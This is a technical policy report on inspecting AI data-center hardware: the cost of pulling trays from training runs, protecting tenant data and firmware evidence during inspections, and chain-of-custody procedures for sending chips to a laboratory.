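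If a technician pulls out a tray, one group loses four pieces of its model and can't finish its calculation. The other groups then can't compute the average, because one of the K terms is missing. A normal step takes about 20 seconds on Meta's largest cluster, so a missing tray would stop the whole run in well under a minute.

The run can't simply continue without the four chips, either. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that the communication software usually needs a complete list of participating chips when it starts. If the list changes, every chip has to go back to the last checkpoint and set up its connections again. The failure domain, meaning the set of chips that must stop when one part is removed, is then every chip in the job.

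### What operators do to limit the loss

Operators have put a lot of work into shortening these stops because hardware fails often. They can use the same tools for an inspection and, unlike with a failure, they know it is coming.

Checkpoints limit how much work the run has to repeat after a stop. Meta's system saves one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so after a sudden failure the run has to repeat about 17 minutes of work on average. Before a planned stop, the operator can save a checkpoint and lose no work. Saving more often reduces the work lost in unplanned stops. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves after every step and slows training by less than 1 percent. It keeps the copies in the machines' own memory and local drives, which is much faster than sending them to remote storage.

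Spare machines let the run restart without waiting for the inspected tray. At Meta, returning all the chips to the scheduler and requesting a new set could take up to five minutes, and keeping a few machines on standby removed most of that delay. ByteDance sizes its standby pool from past failure rates, and a job on 1,024 machines needs only four. Each standby machine is checked and loaded with the necessary software in advance.

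Rack-scale systems need spares in the same rack as the chips they replace, because the fast network inside a rack doesn't reach the next one. Reflection, a US developer of open-weight models, uses 16 of the 18 compute trays in each GB300 rack for its training runs, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The other two do less important work until the training run needs them. If inspectors chose one of the 16, a spare in the same rack could take over, and the rest of the rack could go on training after the restart.

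The spares aren't a fair sample, though inspecting only them would be convenient. Reflection grades its machines and gives the best 16 in each rack to the main job, so the spares are the two weakest. An operator hiding altered trays could also make sure that none of them was ever a spare.

Draining a tray therefore means restarting the run. The operator lets the current step finish, saves a checkpoint, assigns a spare tray and starts the job again. The inspectors can then examine the drained tray for as long as they like.

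### How long a restart takes

Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to 10 minutes on 98,000 GPUs. Part of that time grows with the size of the cluster. Setting up connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart could also take several minutes, because the software first has to compile code and load data.

Reflection had a similar median of 9.7 minutes on a much smaller cluster of 6,144 GPUs. Its run then had a second delay, which most restart figures leave out, while it returned to normal speed. After the first step, it took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90 percent of normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95 percent. The chips still did useful work during that time, but more slowly. Reflection's GPUs averaged 18 percent of their theoretical peak over the run, compared with 21 percent at steady speed, and Reflection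 attributes the difference to these slow returns. The difference is roughly half an hour of full-speed work for each of the run's 103 restarts.

ByteDance can restart a job much faster when it changes only the code and keeps the same machines. On a test cluster of 16,384 GPUs, the job resumed 65 seconds after the request, while a full restart through the scheduler took almost 13 minutes. An inspection has to change at least one machine, so the restart time would probably fall between the two.

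These figures come from different hardware and software. *FailBench* (2026), which tests eight recovery methods on seven training setups, says that no earlier published study had compared the methods on the same cluster. An inspecting body would do better to estimate restart times from each operator's own logs than to apply one standard figure.

### Continuing on fewer chips

A run may also be able to continue while part of the cluster is missing. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192, each with its own copy of the model. When they shut one down, the other 11 paused briefly and then continued without it. The missing replica later copied the current model from the others and rejoined.

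They put the total pause at about three minutes per failure, instead of 10. The pauses they measured add up to nearly five minutes, so the lower figure seems to depend on two fixes that they had not yet retested at full scale. However, one of those minutes was spent detecting that the replica had failed, which a planned inspection wouldn't require.

Training on slightly less data per step might harm the model, but Salpekar and colleagues found no significant effect on final quality in tests with 256 GPUs and small models, even when three replicas dropped out at once. They are uncertain whether this holds at full scale. *SPARe* instead has the groups do some redundant work so that the run can survive the loss of a few of them. This adds computation to every step.

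### A formula for one stop

The cost of a planned stop, in chip-hours, is:

**N × (P + R) + F × H**

- N is the number of chips in the job.
- P is the time the job spends pausing, including saving a checkpoint.
- R is the time it takes to restart.
- F is the number of chips in the failure domain while the tray is out.
- H is the hands-on time, counted until the tray is fit to work again.

If the stop is unplanned, the operator also loses N × L, where L is the time since the last checkpoint.

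Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips in 72-GPU racks, pausing and restarting take 10 minutes in total, and the hands-on work takes six hours. That includes half an hour to open the tray, three hours to work under the cold plates, and two and a half hours for testing. Reflection tests every repaired machine for 2 to 2.5 hours before returning it to service, and an operator would probably want the same after an inspection.

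If a spare rack is available, the whole job loses 10 minutes, or 16,667 chip-hours. The rack with the missing tray then stands idle for six hours, which adds 72 × 6 = 432 chip-hours, for a total of about 17,100. The job can stay on the spare rack afterward, and the inspected rack becomes the new spare, which avoids a second restart.

If there is no spare and the software needs every chip to run, all 100,000 chips in the job sit idle until the tray is back in service. This raises the total to about 617,000 chip-hours.

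Rental prices give a rough idea of what the lost chip time is worth. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the implied price of a B300, the type of GPU in a GB300 rack, at $10.85 per hour on November 28, 2026. The table applies that price to four situations. In the two that involve replicas, the run has 12 replicas and the whole job pauses for three minutes.

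| Situation | Chip-hours lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A spare rack takes over and one replica restarts | 6,400 | $69,000 |
| A spare rack takes over and the whole job restarts | 17,100 | $186,000 |
| No spare, and the run continues without one replica | 56,000 | $610,000 |
| No spare, and the whole run waits | 617,000 | $6.7 million |

Having a spare rack affects the cost far more than anything the inspectors do at the bench. Doubling the hands-on time to 12 hours would add less than $5,000 with a spare and $6.5 million without one. Renting a spare rack for a year would cost about $6.8 million, roughly as much as making the run wait once. An inspection regime could therefore reasonably rule out stopping a large synchronous run until the operator has a spare ready. Most operators will have spares anyway, since they need them for ordinary failures.

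The largest uncertainty is how much work is lost while the run returns to full speed. If a 100,000-chip run lost the equivalent of half an hour at full speed, as Reflection's smaller run did, each restart would lose another 50,000 chip-hours. The $186,000 stop would then cost about $730,000. If the stop were unplanned, repeating the work done since the last checkpoint would add about $300,000 under Meta's checkpoint schedule.

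Prices are uncertain too. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a market whose quotes are "scattered across many venues", and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden oversupply. Older chips, such as the H100, are much cheaper. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, well above what customers were paying. At the transaction price of $2.74, restarting a 100,000-chip run once would cost about $46,000.

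Inspectors can spread the cost of a restart over many trays. If they select 100 trays in different racks, and each rack has a spare, as Reflection's do, the job still restarts only once. The trays themselves account for 100 × 4 × 6 = 2,400 chip-hours, so the whole stop costs about $207,000, or $2,070 per tray. Stopping the run separately for each tray would cost about $18 million.

### How often training runs already stop

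Training runs that cost more than $180 million a week at rental prices already stop many times a week, and sometimes many times a day. This weakens the objection an operator may raise that such an expensive run can't tolerate any stop.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the best-known figures, from training on up to 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours, and 419 of those stops were unexpected. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. The table compares that run with more recent ones. The rates are approximate, and the companies don't all measure lost time the same way.

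| Run | Chips | Stops per day | Stops per day per 10,000 chips | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 8.6 | 5 | Under 10% |
| ByteDance, three-month run (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | 2 | 2 | As little as 3% |
| ByteDance, one-month run (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | 4 | 4 | Slightly more |
| Meta, recurring job (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 32,000 | 9 | 3 | 3–5% |
| Meta, estimate for its largest scale (Salpekar and colleagues) | 100,000 | 80 | 8 | 56%, or 20% with separate replicas |
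| Reflection's Beam | 6,144 | 5 | 8 | 23% overall, 8% in the last 3.4 days |

Bigger jobs stop more often mainly because they have more parts that can fail. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports one or two GPU failures a week during the training of BLOOM, an early open model that used 384 GPUs. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for clusters, cites an estimate that a much larger cluster, with 100,000 network links, will have its first link failure in less than half an hour if each link lasts five years on average.

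Hardware caused 78 percent of the stops in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The GPUs' memory caused 23 percent of all stops, and devices on the servers' internal data connections caused another 18 percent. Software bugs caused 7 percent. Reflection's problems included failed network cards, faults in the switches that link the GPUs in a rack, and several power failures that took down its whole fleet.

Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs deserves some caution because it was calculated, not measured in a long run. It assumes a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery from each, which leaves only eight minutes for training between failures. If the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, a 100,000-GPU run would fail about every 50 minutes and lose about 20 percent of its time. At the failure rate of Reflection's rack-scale cluster, however, a 100,000-chip run would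 stop about every 17 minutes. New hardware may explain part of that rate. *SIGMA* (2025), which covers training on recently introduced accelerators, describes frequent disruptions and new kinds of failure that keep appearing.

Operators chose to make some of the stops, and these are a better comparison for an inspection. Meta planned 47 of the Llama 3 stops, nearly one a day, for purposes such as upgrading firmware and changing the training data. ByteDance's engineers manually restarted a one-month run 31 times, about once a day, to change the code or data. Reflection gave up even more time, using the cluster for other purposes for a total of 1.7 days during its 21.9-day run. That is as long as 245 ten-minute inspection stops.

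One ten-minute stop a day would take up about 0.7 percent of a run's time, or nearly 3 percent if the run resumed as slowly as Reflection's. Operators who already deal with 80 failures a day would barely notice one more stop, but they would notice it more on a cluster that rarely fails. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on models from China Telecom, reports an average of four days between hardware failures and one session that ran uninterrupted for 288 hours. A daily inspection would make that run stop several times as often, though it would still lose only minutes each day.

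Operators have good reasons to care about when a stop happens. A restart can fail, and Reflection's run crashed again 19 times before it had returned to full speed. Stopping tens of thousands of GPUs at once also causes a sudden drop in power use, which can strain a site's electrical supply. An operator investigating an unexplained fault would be right to ask the inspectors to wait a few hours.

### Waiting for the next failure

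Inspectors could avoid most of the cost by waiting until the run stops for some other reason. ByteDance already does this with updates that aren't urgent. Its system holds them until the next failure and applies them during the recovery. If nothing fails within a set period, such as 24 hours, the system stops the run and applies them anyway.

An inspection could follow the same rule. Inspectors would seal the selected trays on arrival and leave them running. At the next failure, the operator would restart the job on spare trays and release the sealed ones for inspection. The run has to restart anyway, so the inspection adds only the hands-on time. At the B300 price, that time costs about $260 for one tray or $26,000 for 100.

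Inspectors usually wouldn't have to wait long for a failure to stop the run. At Meta's estimated failure rate, a 100,000-chip run would stop within about 20 minutes. Reflection's run stopped about every five hours. On a cluster as reliable as TeleChat2's, inspectors would usually have to wait the full 24 hours and then ask for a planned stop. The operator could fake a failure to choose when the inspection happens, but this wouldn't help it much, because the trays are already sealed.

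The main drawback is that the inspection would complicate repairs. Engineers recovering from a failure want to change as little as possible, so that they can tell what caused any new problem. Wan and colleagues avoid bringing in new machines during code updates for this reason. If the operator replaced 100 trays during a repair and the run crashed an hour later, there would be 100 more possible causes to check. Testing the spares beforehand would help, as would running inspected trays on less important work for a few days before returning them to the main job. When engineers can't explain a failure, it would be better to skip the inspection and wait for the next failure.

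### Machines that can leave one at a time

Stopping chips is much less disruptive when they are doing inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. An inference fleet runs many copies of the model, each on a fairly small number of chips, and the copies don't exchange results. To stop one copy, the operator stops sending it new requests, lets it finish the ones it has, and shuts it down. The other copies handle its share of the requests.

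The first part of the formula is then close to zero, because no large job has to restart. If one copy of the model fills a 72-GPU rack, taking the rack offline for six hours loses 432 chip-hours, worth about $4,700. If the copy fits on a single tray, the cost falls to about $260. The operator needs enough spare capacity to handle the requests, so a quiet time of day would be best.

Reinforcement learning falls between inference and synchronous training. A model attempts many tasks, and the system adjusts it according to how well each attempt went. Most chips produce the attempts, which is ordinary inference, and a smaller group of trainer chips updates the model. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs this way for four weeks, with roughly 80 percent on inference.

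When an inference machine failed, Reflection's software moved its work to a healthy machine while the trainer continued. Only trainer failures, about 16 percent of all failures, required the whole job to restart. Of 99 recorded failures, the system resolved 89 automatically. Even when a fault took out several racks at once, the run lost only about 7 percent of the groups of attempts in one batch. The connections inside a rack can still force neighboring machines to stop, so a failure may affect more than one tray.

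If inspectors had picked a tray from that job at random, there would therefore have been about an 80 percent chance that the operator could drain it without stopping the trainer. If they picked a trainer tray, the restart would affect at most 10,500 chips. A 10-minute restart would therefore lose up to 1,750 chip-hours, worth about $19,000. The loss would probably be smaller, because the inference machines can keep working for a while without the trainer.

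Reflection's reinforcement learning used about 7 million chip-hours, compared with 3.2 million for the synchronous run before it. Inference machines accounted for more than half of the chip-hours across both stages. If other developers divide their computing similarly, inspectors could examine much of a cluster without stopping a synchronous job.

Inspectors should still draw trays from the whole cluster, including those used for training. Otherwise, an operator could keep its altered chips in the jobs that are expensive to interrupt. Operators can also move chips between jobs at every restart, so inspectors should draw from a list of tray serial numbers, regardless of what work each tray is doing that day.

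## Protecting customer data and trade secrets during a visit

Draining a tray moves its work to other machines but doesn't necessarily erase the data left on the tray. A tray picked at random may still hold a company's model, its customers' data and the operator's passwords. Even an empty tray shows a visitor how the operator builds and cools its machines. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, because the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may also make it less secure. They consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing access to chips, and they list leaks of sensitive information among the risks.

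### What a visitor could learn or take

The risk depends on whether a visitor only looks, handles hardware, or connects a device to it.

| What the operator wants to protect | How it could get out | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size, network layout and tenants' names | Looking | Covers over neighboring racks, blank screens, and an examination room away from the hall |
| Custom boards and cooling designs | Looking, especially once the lid is off | An instrument that reports only whether a board matches a reference |
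| Models and customer data on drives | Handling, if someone pockets a drive | Encrypting the drives and removing them first |
| Models and customer data in memory | Connecting a device to a running tray | Draining the tray and cutting its power |
| Keys and passwords stored on the boards | Connecting a device or taking a part | Keeping inspectors' equipment off the operator's ports |

The worst loss would probably be a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could run the model without paying to train it. One tray can hold all of a model's weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports running a model with 229 billion parameters on four B200 GPUs, as many GPUs as a tray in a 72-GPU rack holds. Trays doing inference may be more sensitive than those in a large training run, where four chips usually hold only part of the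 model.

Inspectors can't see a model's weights by looking at a rack, but they can't be made to forget what they do see. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, even a site's location or computing capacity could reveal strategic information. Covers can't hide capacity from inspectors counting trays, so a host that considers its capacity secret has to settle who will learn it before agreeing to inspections.

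### Clearing the tray

Once the operator has cleared all jobs from a tray and shut it down, cutting the power erases its volatile memory, including the fast memory packaged with the GPUs. This usually takes seconds or minutes at room temperature, so a short wait before anyone lifts the lid gives a comfortable margin.

Many other parts keep their data without power. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for one GPU server from 2021 lists 32 megabytes of startup code, 8 gigabytes of storage for the management controller (a small computer that technicians use to run the server remotely), and a security chip that holds encryption keys. The power supplies also contain firmware. One optional storage card has a backup memory that saves recent data when the power fails, so unplugging the server could preserve customer data instead of erasing it. The operator should shut the machine down properly and remove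 that card along with the drives.

Inspections would need a list like this for every tray model, and each list would have to cover the GPUs, which Dell's leaves out.

The operator could wipe the drives instead of removing them. If a drive encrypts everything it stores, destroying the key makes the data unreadable almost at once. This is called cryptographic erasure. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, expanded its guidance on which keys qualify and how to destroy them. The revised guidance also covers how far to trust a vendor's own wiping function, according to the announcement, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. Removing a drive means the operator doesn't have to trust that function, and the technician can put the drive back with its data intact.

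Nvidia already sells a service that lets customers keep failed components they would otherwise have to return, because the components may contain sensitive data. One version covers network switches as well as servers.

An operator could hide something in any part it is allowed to withhold from inspectors. Inspectors should watch each of these parts come out, check it against the parts list, and keep it in view in a sealed bag until it goes back. If a part looks wrong, they could have the operator destroy it in front of them and install a new one. This would keep the data secret and remove the suspicious part, but also destroy any evidence of cheating. X-raying the part first could preserve some of that evidence.

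Covers and a ban on personal devices address most of the remaining risks. Phones, watches and hearing aids with radios can record or transmit, so the site needs approved substitutes for any medical device an inspector can't leave at the gate. The inspectors' photographs and video should stay in the building, like the footage from the aisle cameras.

### Reporting only an agreed result

Inspectors still have to learn something from the tray, and for a custom board even a photograph may reveal too much. Nuclear scientists have worked on a harder version of this problem, in which a country wants to prove to inspectors that the warhead it is dismantling is real without showing how it works.

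Warhead inspections usually protect secrets with an information barrier. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes this as a layer of electronics or software that hides the raw measurements and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". The instrument can check the warhead for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, but the list of attributes may itself be secret. Or it can compare the warhead with a template, an item that both sides accept as genuine.

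*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) says a good method must accept real warheads, reject fakes and reveal no secrets. By then, fear of revealing secrets had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

A chip inspection could use the template method. A closed box would photograph or X-ray the tray, compare the image with one of a reference board, and report whether they match. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what the box compares and how large a difference counts as a failure. Letting inspectors add questions during the visit would undermine the box's protection of confidential details, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish a million possibilities.

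The host fears that the inspection instrument secretly records the tray, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to pass everything. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes both dangers in warhead inspections, where a hidden flaw in the instrument can leak secrets or clear fake warheads.

Arms-control specialists call the host's check certification and the inspectors' check authentication. Certification gives the host a good opportunity to tamper, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), because it may involve taking the instrument apart with no inspector present. Giving the host a duplicate to take apart avoids much of this problem, because the inspectors never use the duplicate.

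Simple instruments are also easier to trust. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an information barrier built from analog circuits, because nobody can fully inspect the tiny features of a modern digital chip. In a demonstration, the barrier distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium fake with high confidence. A board scanner could hardly be that simple, because it needs a camera and a processor to compare images. But it could still use old, slow chips with large features, and have no radio.

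**Finding a genuine template.** Warhead inspectors could take a template warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, on the reasoning that a country's deterrent depends on its missiles carrying real warheads. That reasoning doesn't apply to chips, because an altered accelerator may train models just as well as a genuine one. A reference board would have to come from the maker, or from several unrelated buyers whose boards inspectors could compare.

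A scanner may fail genuine boards because they differ from each other more than it allows for. If it wrongly failed 1 percent of trays, a sample of 300 would produce about three false alarms, and a result of "fail" alone wouldn't help anyone resolve them. The rules should let inspectors see a small image of the area that didn't match, and then more of the board if the operator can't explain the difference.

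Most inspections wouldn't need a barrier this strict. Nvidia sells its trays to many customers, so a rival can buy one and study it, and Nvidia has published the rack's mechanical design. Ordinary photographs that stay on site should be enough for those trays. The strict barrier is easier to justify for boards that a company designs for its own use, such as Google's.

### When a wipe destroys the evidence

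Cloud companies often reinstall a machine's firmware between tenants, in case the last tenant altered it. An operator that did this before an inspection would also erase any changes it had made itself, and it could say that it was only protecting its customer.

Protecting customer data only partly conflicts with checking for altered firmware, because customer data and firmware are mostly stored in different places. In Dell's server, normal software can write to the memory and drives but not to most of the chips that hold firmware. Cutting the power and removing the drives therefore clears out nearly all the customer data while leaving most of the firmware for inspectors to check. The table compares four orders in which to do the work.

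| Order of work | Customer data | Evidence of altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe everything and reinstall firmware, then inspect | Safe | Mostly gone |
| Inspect before clearing anything | Exposed | Intact |
| Cut power and remove drives, then inspect | Safe if the parts list is complete | Stored firmware survives, but code held only in memory is gone |
| Record signed measurements, cut power and remove drives, inspect, then reinstall firmware | Safe if the parts list is complete | Stored firmware survives, along with a record of what the chips reported while running |

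The last order is the best of the four. In more detail, it would work like this:

1. Inspectors choose a tray and seal it. If the operator resets it or changes its firmware without them after that, the tray counts as failed.
2. Every device in the tray that can sign a report does so, using a fresh random number from the inspectors.
3. The operator drains the tray, shuts it down and removes the parts that hold customer data.
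4. A jointly checked reader compares the firmware stored on the boards with the approved versions and with the reports from step 2.
5. Inspectors examine the boards.
6. If nothing looks wrong, the operator reinstalls the firmware, puts the drives back and tests the tray.

The signed reports reveal almost nothing about a tenant's work. But they can show a machine's firmware version, which would help an attacker look for unpatched flaws, so the full reports should stay on site.

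Collecting reports only from the GPUs would miss many other components. An Nvidia version list for GB300 systems has separate entries for the startup code, the management controller and three kinds of network device, and also covers the rack's switches and power supplies. Some of these devices may not be able to sign a report.

Step 4 catches a device that reports approved firmware while storing something else. The reader would have to ignore the areas that hold settings and logs, because these differ between machines. It can't read code stored inside a sealed chip package, so inspectors have only the signature for that code.

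Inspectors would still miss code that exists only in running memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the hardware stops anyone from changing a GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. Someone who got around that protection could still pass step 2, and the shutdown would then erase the altered code.

If inspectors demanded a copy of the memory before the shutdown, few tenants would agree, because four B200 GPUs have about 730 gigabytes of usable memory and the copy might include a tenant's whole model. The operator could overwrite the tenant's data before the copying, but it could overwrite its own hidden code at the same time.

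This gap seems tolerable for most purposes. A cheater who keeps altered code only in memory must reload it from a stored copy on every altered machine after each power cut. That involves more people and files that could reveal the scheme than a one-time firmware change would.

### What confidential computing protects, and against whom

An operator could also reduce the exposure by running its GPUs in confidential computing mode. Nvidia designed this mode to protect a tenant's data from the operator and from other tenants, but some of its protections also work against an inspector.

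Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the mode disables the GPU's debugging port and limits the management controller to basic health data. An inspector who plugged into a running machine would therefore get much less from the GPU. The encryption keys also disappear when the GPU resets. However, the same restrictions stop an honest inspector from using these connections to look for tampering.

Coverage depends on the chip generation. In an eight-GPU server with Hopper chips such as the H100, data passes between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts those links, but Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a limit of eight GPUs per protected group, so a job spread across a 72-GPU rack would exceed it. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin is the first system to protect a whole rack, according to VentureBeat. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-native performance" from it.

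Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption as one of the chip's improvements but couldn't test it, because no cloud company then offered the chip with this feature enabled. *CloakLM* (2026) says that Blackwell controls which programs may read the memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, because decrypting a model's weights at every step would be too slow. Operators should assume that the memory is readable and clear it by cutting the power.

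A more serious weakness involves the ordinary processor beside the GPU, because the whole arrangement depends on it. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that one of Nvidia's goals was to protect against devices that spy on the connection between a processor and its memory. Two months later, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that used such a device on Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek reported that it could extract keys that let an attacker compromise Nvidia's GPU protection too.

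AMD plans no fix for the attack on trusted execution environments described in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because it considers physical attacks outside the technology's scope. Intel takes the same position, according to *TEE.fail* (2025).

*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an attacker has to install the device on the machine, so well-guarded data centers are harder to attack this way. But an inspection brings outsiders much closer to the hardware than usual. The attack is also a problem for inspectors, because an operator could use stolen keys to fake the signed reports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that confidential computing would withstand attacks from every state.

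*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that confidential computing slows well-configured inference by about 1 to 3 percent and training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13 percent. If a 100,000-chip training run also lost 10 percent, the loss would be worth about $2.6 million a day at the B300 rental price, or 14 times the cost of stopping the run once with a spare rack ready. Confidential computing is therefore a reasonable extra precaution for inference, but turning it on for training just because inspectors might visit makes little sense. Draining a tray and cutting its power protects the data better and costs much less.

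### Inspectors as spies or saboteurs

An operator has to consider that an inspector may work for a foreign intelligence service. A spy could memorize the hall's layout for a later break-in, or note which equipment the site uses and pass that on to hackers. Limiting who enters the server hall reduces this risk. Someone with only a moment's access could also sabotage equipment by damaging a connector, dropping debris into an open coolant loop or leaving a small device on a board.

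Sabotage is much harder if the operator's technicians do all the handling. The operator should also count every tool in and out, and photograph the boards again before the lid goes back on. The software that inspectors use to find added components works equally well for finding anything they left behind.

The firmware reader needs special care because a device that can read a chip can often write to it too. The host should check that the reader's writing circuit is physically missing, not just switched off. Reinstalling the firmware after the inspection would remove most of what a saboteur could have planted in software. Before returning the tray to service, the operator could run it on an isolated network for a few days and watch for unexpected traffic.

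These precautions also matter if the inspectors find an altered board. The operator could claim that an inspector planted it, and without a continuous recording nobody could disprove that. The operator should then put a spare tray in the rack and leave the suspect one untouched, under both sides' seals, until they settle the dispute.

### What operators owe their tenants

Hosting contracts commonly restrict who may see a customer's data, and privacy laws can also apply. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and US laws on health and financial records among the reasons customers want confidential computing. If inspectors see only a tray with no power and no drives, they have no customer data to read. The operator's lawyers would still have to confirm this for each country and contract.

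Security standards are less of an obstacle because they generally require an operator to control and record visits, not to refuse them. The operator could give the tenant a short record of each inspection showing when the tray stopped work, which drives were removed, who was in the room and which firmware was reinstalled. The tenant could show this record to its auditors.

The operator should tell the tenant about an inspection only after inspectors have sealed the tray, because the tenant may own the chips or have helped to alter them. Contracts that promise earlier notice would need an exception.

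## Moving a chip to the laboratory without losing track of it

Some kinds of tampering show up only when a laboratory images or dismantles the chip. The result can settle whether tampering occurred only if both sides accept that the chip examined came from the rack the inspectors chose. An operator might dispute a bad result by claiming that someone switched the chip on the way, and the inspecting body might suspect the operator of a switch if the result is clean. Both sides can check such claims against a chain of custody, which is an unbroken record linking the selected chip to the one examined.

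Published proposals treat this step briefly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors select a random sample of chips by identifier and the operator provide access to them, while cameras monitor for tampering in data centers, in storage and in transit. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a way to verify rules on large training runs, also considers sending the chips to a neutral site. The operator could remove storage devices first and would not have to let inspectors into the data center.

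For a rack like the GB300, sending the whole tray makes sense. Even if only one GPU were removed, the operator would probably lose the board it sits on. If the tray is sent intact, nobody has to lift its cold plates in the data center, and the laboratory receives a second board from the same machine.

### A custody log for one tray

The log below follows an imaginary tray from a cluster with five halls of 10,000 trays each. Both sides sign every entry.

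| Time | Log entry | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:35 | Both sides sign a list of every tray's serial number and position. A first draw picks hall 3. | The operator renumbering trays after the draw |
| 09:55 | In hall 3, a second draw picks tray 1,093. | Either side choosing the tray |
| 09:59 | An inspector photographs the tray in its slot and seals it there. | A switch before removal |
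| 10:04 | The tray's four GPUs sign a fresh challenge, and their keys match the registry. | The right label on the wrong chips |
| 16:20 | A failure stops the training run. The operator moves the job to a spare tray. The four GPUs sign again and run a timing test. | Firmware changes since the morning, or a key copied to another chip |
| 16:50 | Inspectors check the seal and watch a technician shut down and remove the tray. | A switch on the way to the bench |
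| 17:30 | The technician opens the lid and takes out the drives. Both sides keep photographs of the boards. | A later argument about when a scratch or an extra part appeared |
| 18:15 | The technician drains the coolant and closes the lid. Each side seals the lid and the transport case. | Either side opening the tray alone |
| Day 2, 08:00 | The case leaves with an escort from each side. | A switch on the road |
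| Day 4, 11:30 | The laboratory compares the seals with their photographs and signs for the case. | The laboratory accepting a substitute |
| Day 4, 12:00 | The case goes into a filmed store with two locks. Each side holds one key. | A switch overnight |
| Day 9, 09:00 | With both sides watching, the laboratory opens the tray, repeats the timing test, removes board 1 and reseals board 2. | A claim that the laboratory examined a different chip |
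| Days 9–40 | The laboratory examines board 1 and logs every image it takes and every piece it cuts off. | A claim that the laboratory's own work caused the damage |
| Day 70 | The deadline for disputes passes. The laboratory destroys the remains of board 1 in front of witnesses and returns board 2. | Leaked design secrets, or a fragment that nobody can account for |

The timing test records each chip's physical fingerprint, and the laboratory needs a bench with power and cooling to repeat it.

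Each side puts its own seals on the case because whoever makes a seal can probably make a duplicate. To open the case unnoticed, a cheater would also have to forge the other side's seal.

An operator may worry that signing the log means accepting what the inspectors did. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires inspectors, before leaving, to give the host their preliminary findings and a list of the samples they are taking. The host's representative countersigns only to show awareness of the contents. A chip log could work the same way, with space beside each entry for objections.

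The custody log continues after the laboratory examines the chip. Under *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*, guidance from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) on investigating alleged weapons use, investigators keep custody records from the time they take a sample until it is destroyed.

### Drawing a tray that neither side can choose

Inspectors could rig the draw to reach a particular tenant's machine, and the operator could rig it to steer inspectors toward a clean tray.

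Both sides can prevent this by contributing to the draw. Each writes down a number from 0 to 9,999 and puts it in an envelope. Once both envelopes are on the table, they open them and add the numbers, subtracting 10,000 if the total is 10,000 or more. The log shows 6,877 from the inspectors and 4,216 from the operator, which add up to 11,093 and give tray 1,093. Every tray has the same chance of being drawn if at least one side picks its number at random.

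The signed list has to come before the draw. Otherwise the operator could wait for the result and then decide which machine was number 1,093. If the halls differ in size, each hall's chance of being picked in the first draw should be proportional to its number of trays.

### Between the draw and the removal

The procedure is weakest between announcing the chosen tray and removing it, when the operator knows which tray the inspectors want and still has it in the rack. In the log, this gap lasts almost seven hours because the inspectors wait until a failure stops the training run. A technician working at the pace assumed earlier could replace an altered tray in two hours. A prepared team with a clean tray already on a lift might need only 15 minutes.

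Sealing the tray in its slot reduces the unguarded time to four minutes. The log records two draws, first of a hall and then of a tray, for the same reason. If the inspectors drew from all 50,000 trays in a meeting room, they might need 15 minutes to reach the right hall. Drawing the hall first lets them make that walk before anyone knows which tray will be chosen. The operator learns the hall early, but it can't clean up 10,000 trays in 15 minutes. A second inspector can watch the aisles on camera for the last four minutes.

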